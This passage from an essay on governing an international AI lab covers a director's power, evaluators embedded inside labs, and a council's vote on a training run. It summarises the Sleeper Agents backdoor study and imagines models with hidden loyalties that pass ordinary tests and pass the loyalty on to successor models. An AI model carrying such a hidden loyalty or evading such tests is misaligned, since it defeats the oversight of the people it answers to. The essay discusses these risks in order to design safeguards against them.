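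They describe three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, their developers could build hidden loyalties into them, or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that give them a decisive advantage in areas such as weapons, strategy or hacking. The head of an AI lab is well placed to use all three.

Ordinary directors are limited by their dependence on staff, though no treaty mentions this. CERN's director-general could not secretly redirect the laboratory to a private purpose, because thousands of scientists would have to help and many of them would talk. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of power in 2023 when they threatened to leave, although they did so to support their chief executive. Staff lose much of this power as AI agents take over the work.

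AI labs still depend heavily on people, so a director could not yet run one with agents alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, and failed about three quarters of the hardest coding tasks. But the same agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, and monitoring those runs is how people in a lab notice that something is wrong. If the director controls the agents that do the monitoring, fewer people will be in a position to object.

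Hidden loyalty is probably the hardest of these dangers to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write faulty code only when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Someone could in principle train a model to help a particular person only under certain conditions. If that model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

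The ban on such loyalties in Forethought's draft treaty is worth having, but it only covers how the model is supposed to behave. The lab also needs ways to check:

- No one, including the director, should be able to change a model's training without a second person from a different team approving it.
- The director should use the same monitored version of each model as other staff.
- Independent testers should look for hidden loyalties, and examine the training data as well as the finished model.

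Checking whether a model secretly serves the director requires tests designed for that purpose. Testers normally ask whether a model might work against its developer's intentions. A model that secretly served the director could pass those tests, because it would be doing what its developer wanted.

All this matters more if the lab's models are the best available. If companies elsewhere have better ones, a director could not use the lab's models to overpower anybody, so a strong director would do little harm. In Forethought's plan, by contrast, the project would ideally be the only one building the most capable AI. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member fears losing power to the others and will insist on checks. But those checks would be lost if the members had already handed these decisions to the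 director.

### How the council can find out what is happening

A council that votes on a training run may know only what the director has told it. Two AI companies have recently tried to inform outsiders another way, by letting independent evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues in the risk department.

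OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published their terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
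| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact certain categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

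Limits on what outside evaluators may publish can remove a great deal of evidence from their reports. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on the redacted evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

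These limits would matter less to a council, which could see what the public can't. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can also bring the committee any disputes about access. A joint lab should copy this arrangement, with its council in the committee's place.

OpenAI's control over access is more worrying. It decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed material, and it can refuse individual Transluce staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks those conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.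 OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has granted. He adds that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. This seems too dismissive of METR's findings, since METR published an uncomfortable conclusion about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. But Gyges is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

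A treaty could remove that weakness. The council would appoint the assessors and pay them from a part of the budget that the director can't cut. The assessors would choose what to investigate. They would have a right to see any model, record or message and to speak privately to any employee, and only the council could end their access. The council would still need to appoint enough assessors, because six can't follow everything in a lab that runs thousands of experiments.

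Giving nine governments the unredacted evidence could help AI companies in some of those countries. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Every member should get the assessors' conclusions at the same time. Delegates who want the technical evidence could read it in a secure room at the lab, without taking copies.

### From the director's proposal to the council's vote

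Suppose a lab with nine equal members has just finished a model, and its director wants to train the next one with ten times as much computing. The treaty requires six votes for any run more than three times as large as the last. The decision might go like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The director sends the proposal to all nine members and the assessors. It gives the cost, the purpose, the expected abilities and the projects that will lose computing time. |
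| 2 to 20 | The assessors test small trial versions. The director expects the model to stay below the lab's threshold for hacking ability, but they expect it to cross it before the end of the run. |
| 22 | The standing committee questions both. Two small members complain that the run would stop work on their medical models for four months. |
| 30 | The director revises the plan, keeps 15% of the computers for other projects and adds a stop halfway through for the assessors to test the model. |
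| 42 | The council votes. Five states are in favour, two are against and two abstain, so the proposal fails. |
| 45 | The director adds a condition that no member may use the model for hacking without a separate vote. One of the abstaining states now votes yes, and the proposal passes with six votes. |

The voting rule decided the result on day 42. If abstentions had not counted, as at the OPCW, five votes out of seven would have been enough, and the lab would have started the run without the condition on hacking.

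The council never discussed the model's design, its training data or who would work on it. Delegates argued about cost, danger and fairness between members, which they could judge once they had the assessors' report as well as the director's. If the model crosses the threshold, the agreed precautions take effect that day and the standing committee can stop the run.

The process took 45 days. By METR's estimate of the current pace, AI advances as much in that time as it used to in about three months. The director could run smaller experiments while waiting, but the wait would be much longer if the council met only twice a year. The six votes also cover only the training. When the model is ready, the director has to return to the council with test results, instead of forecasts, and ask for permission to deploy it.
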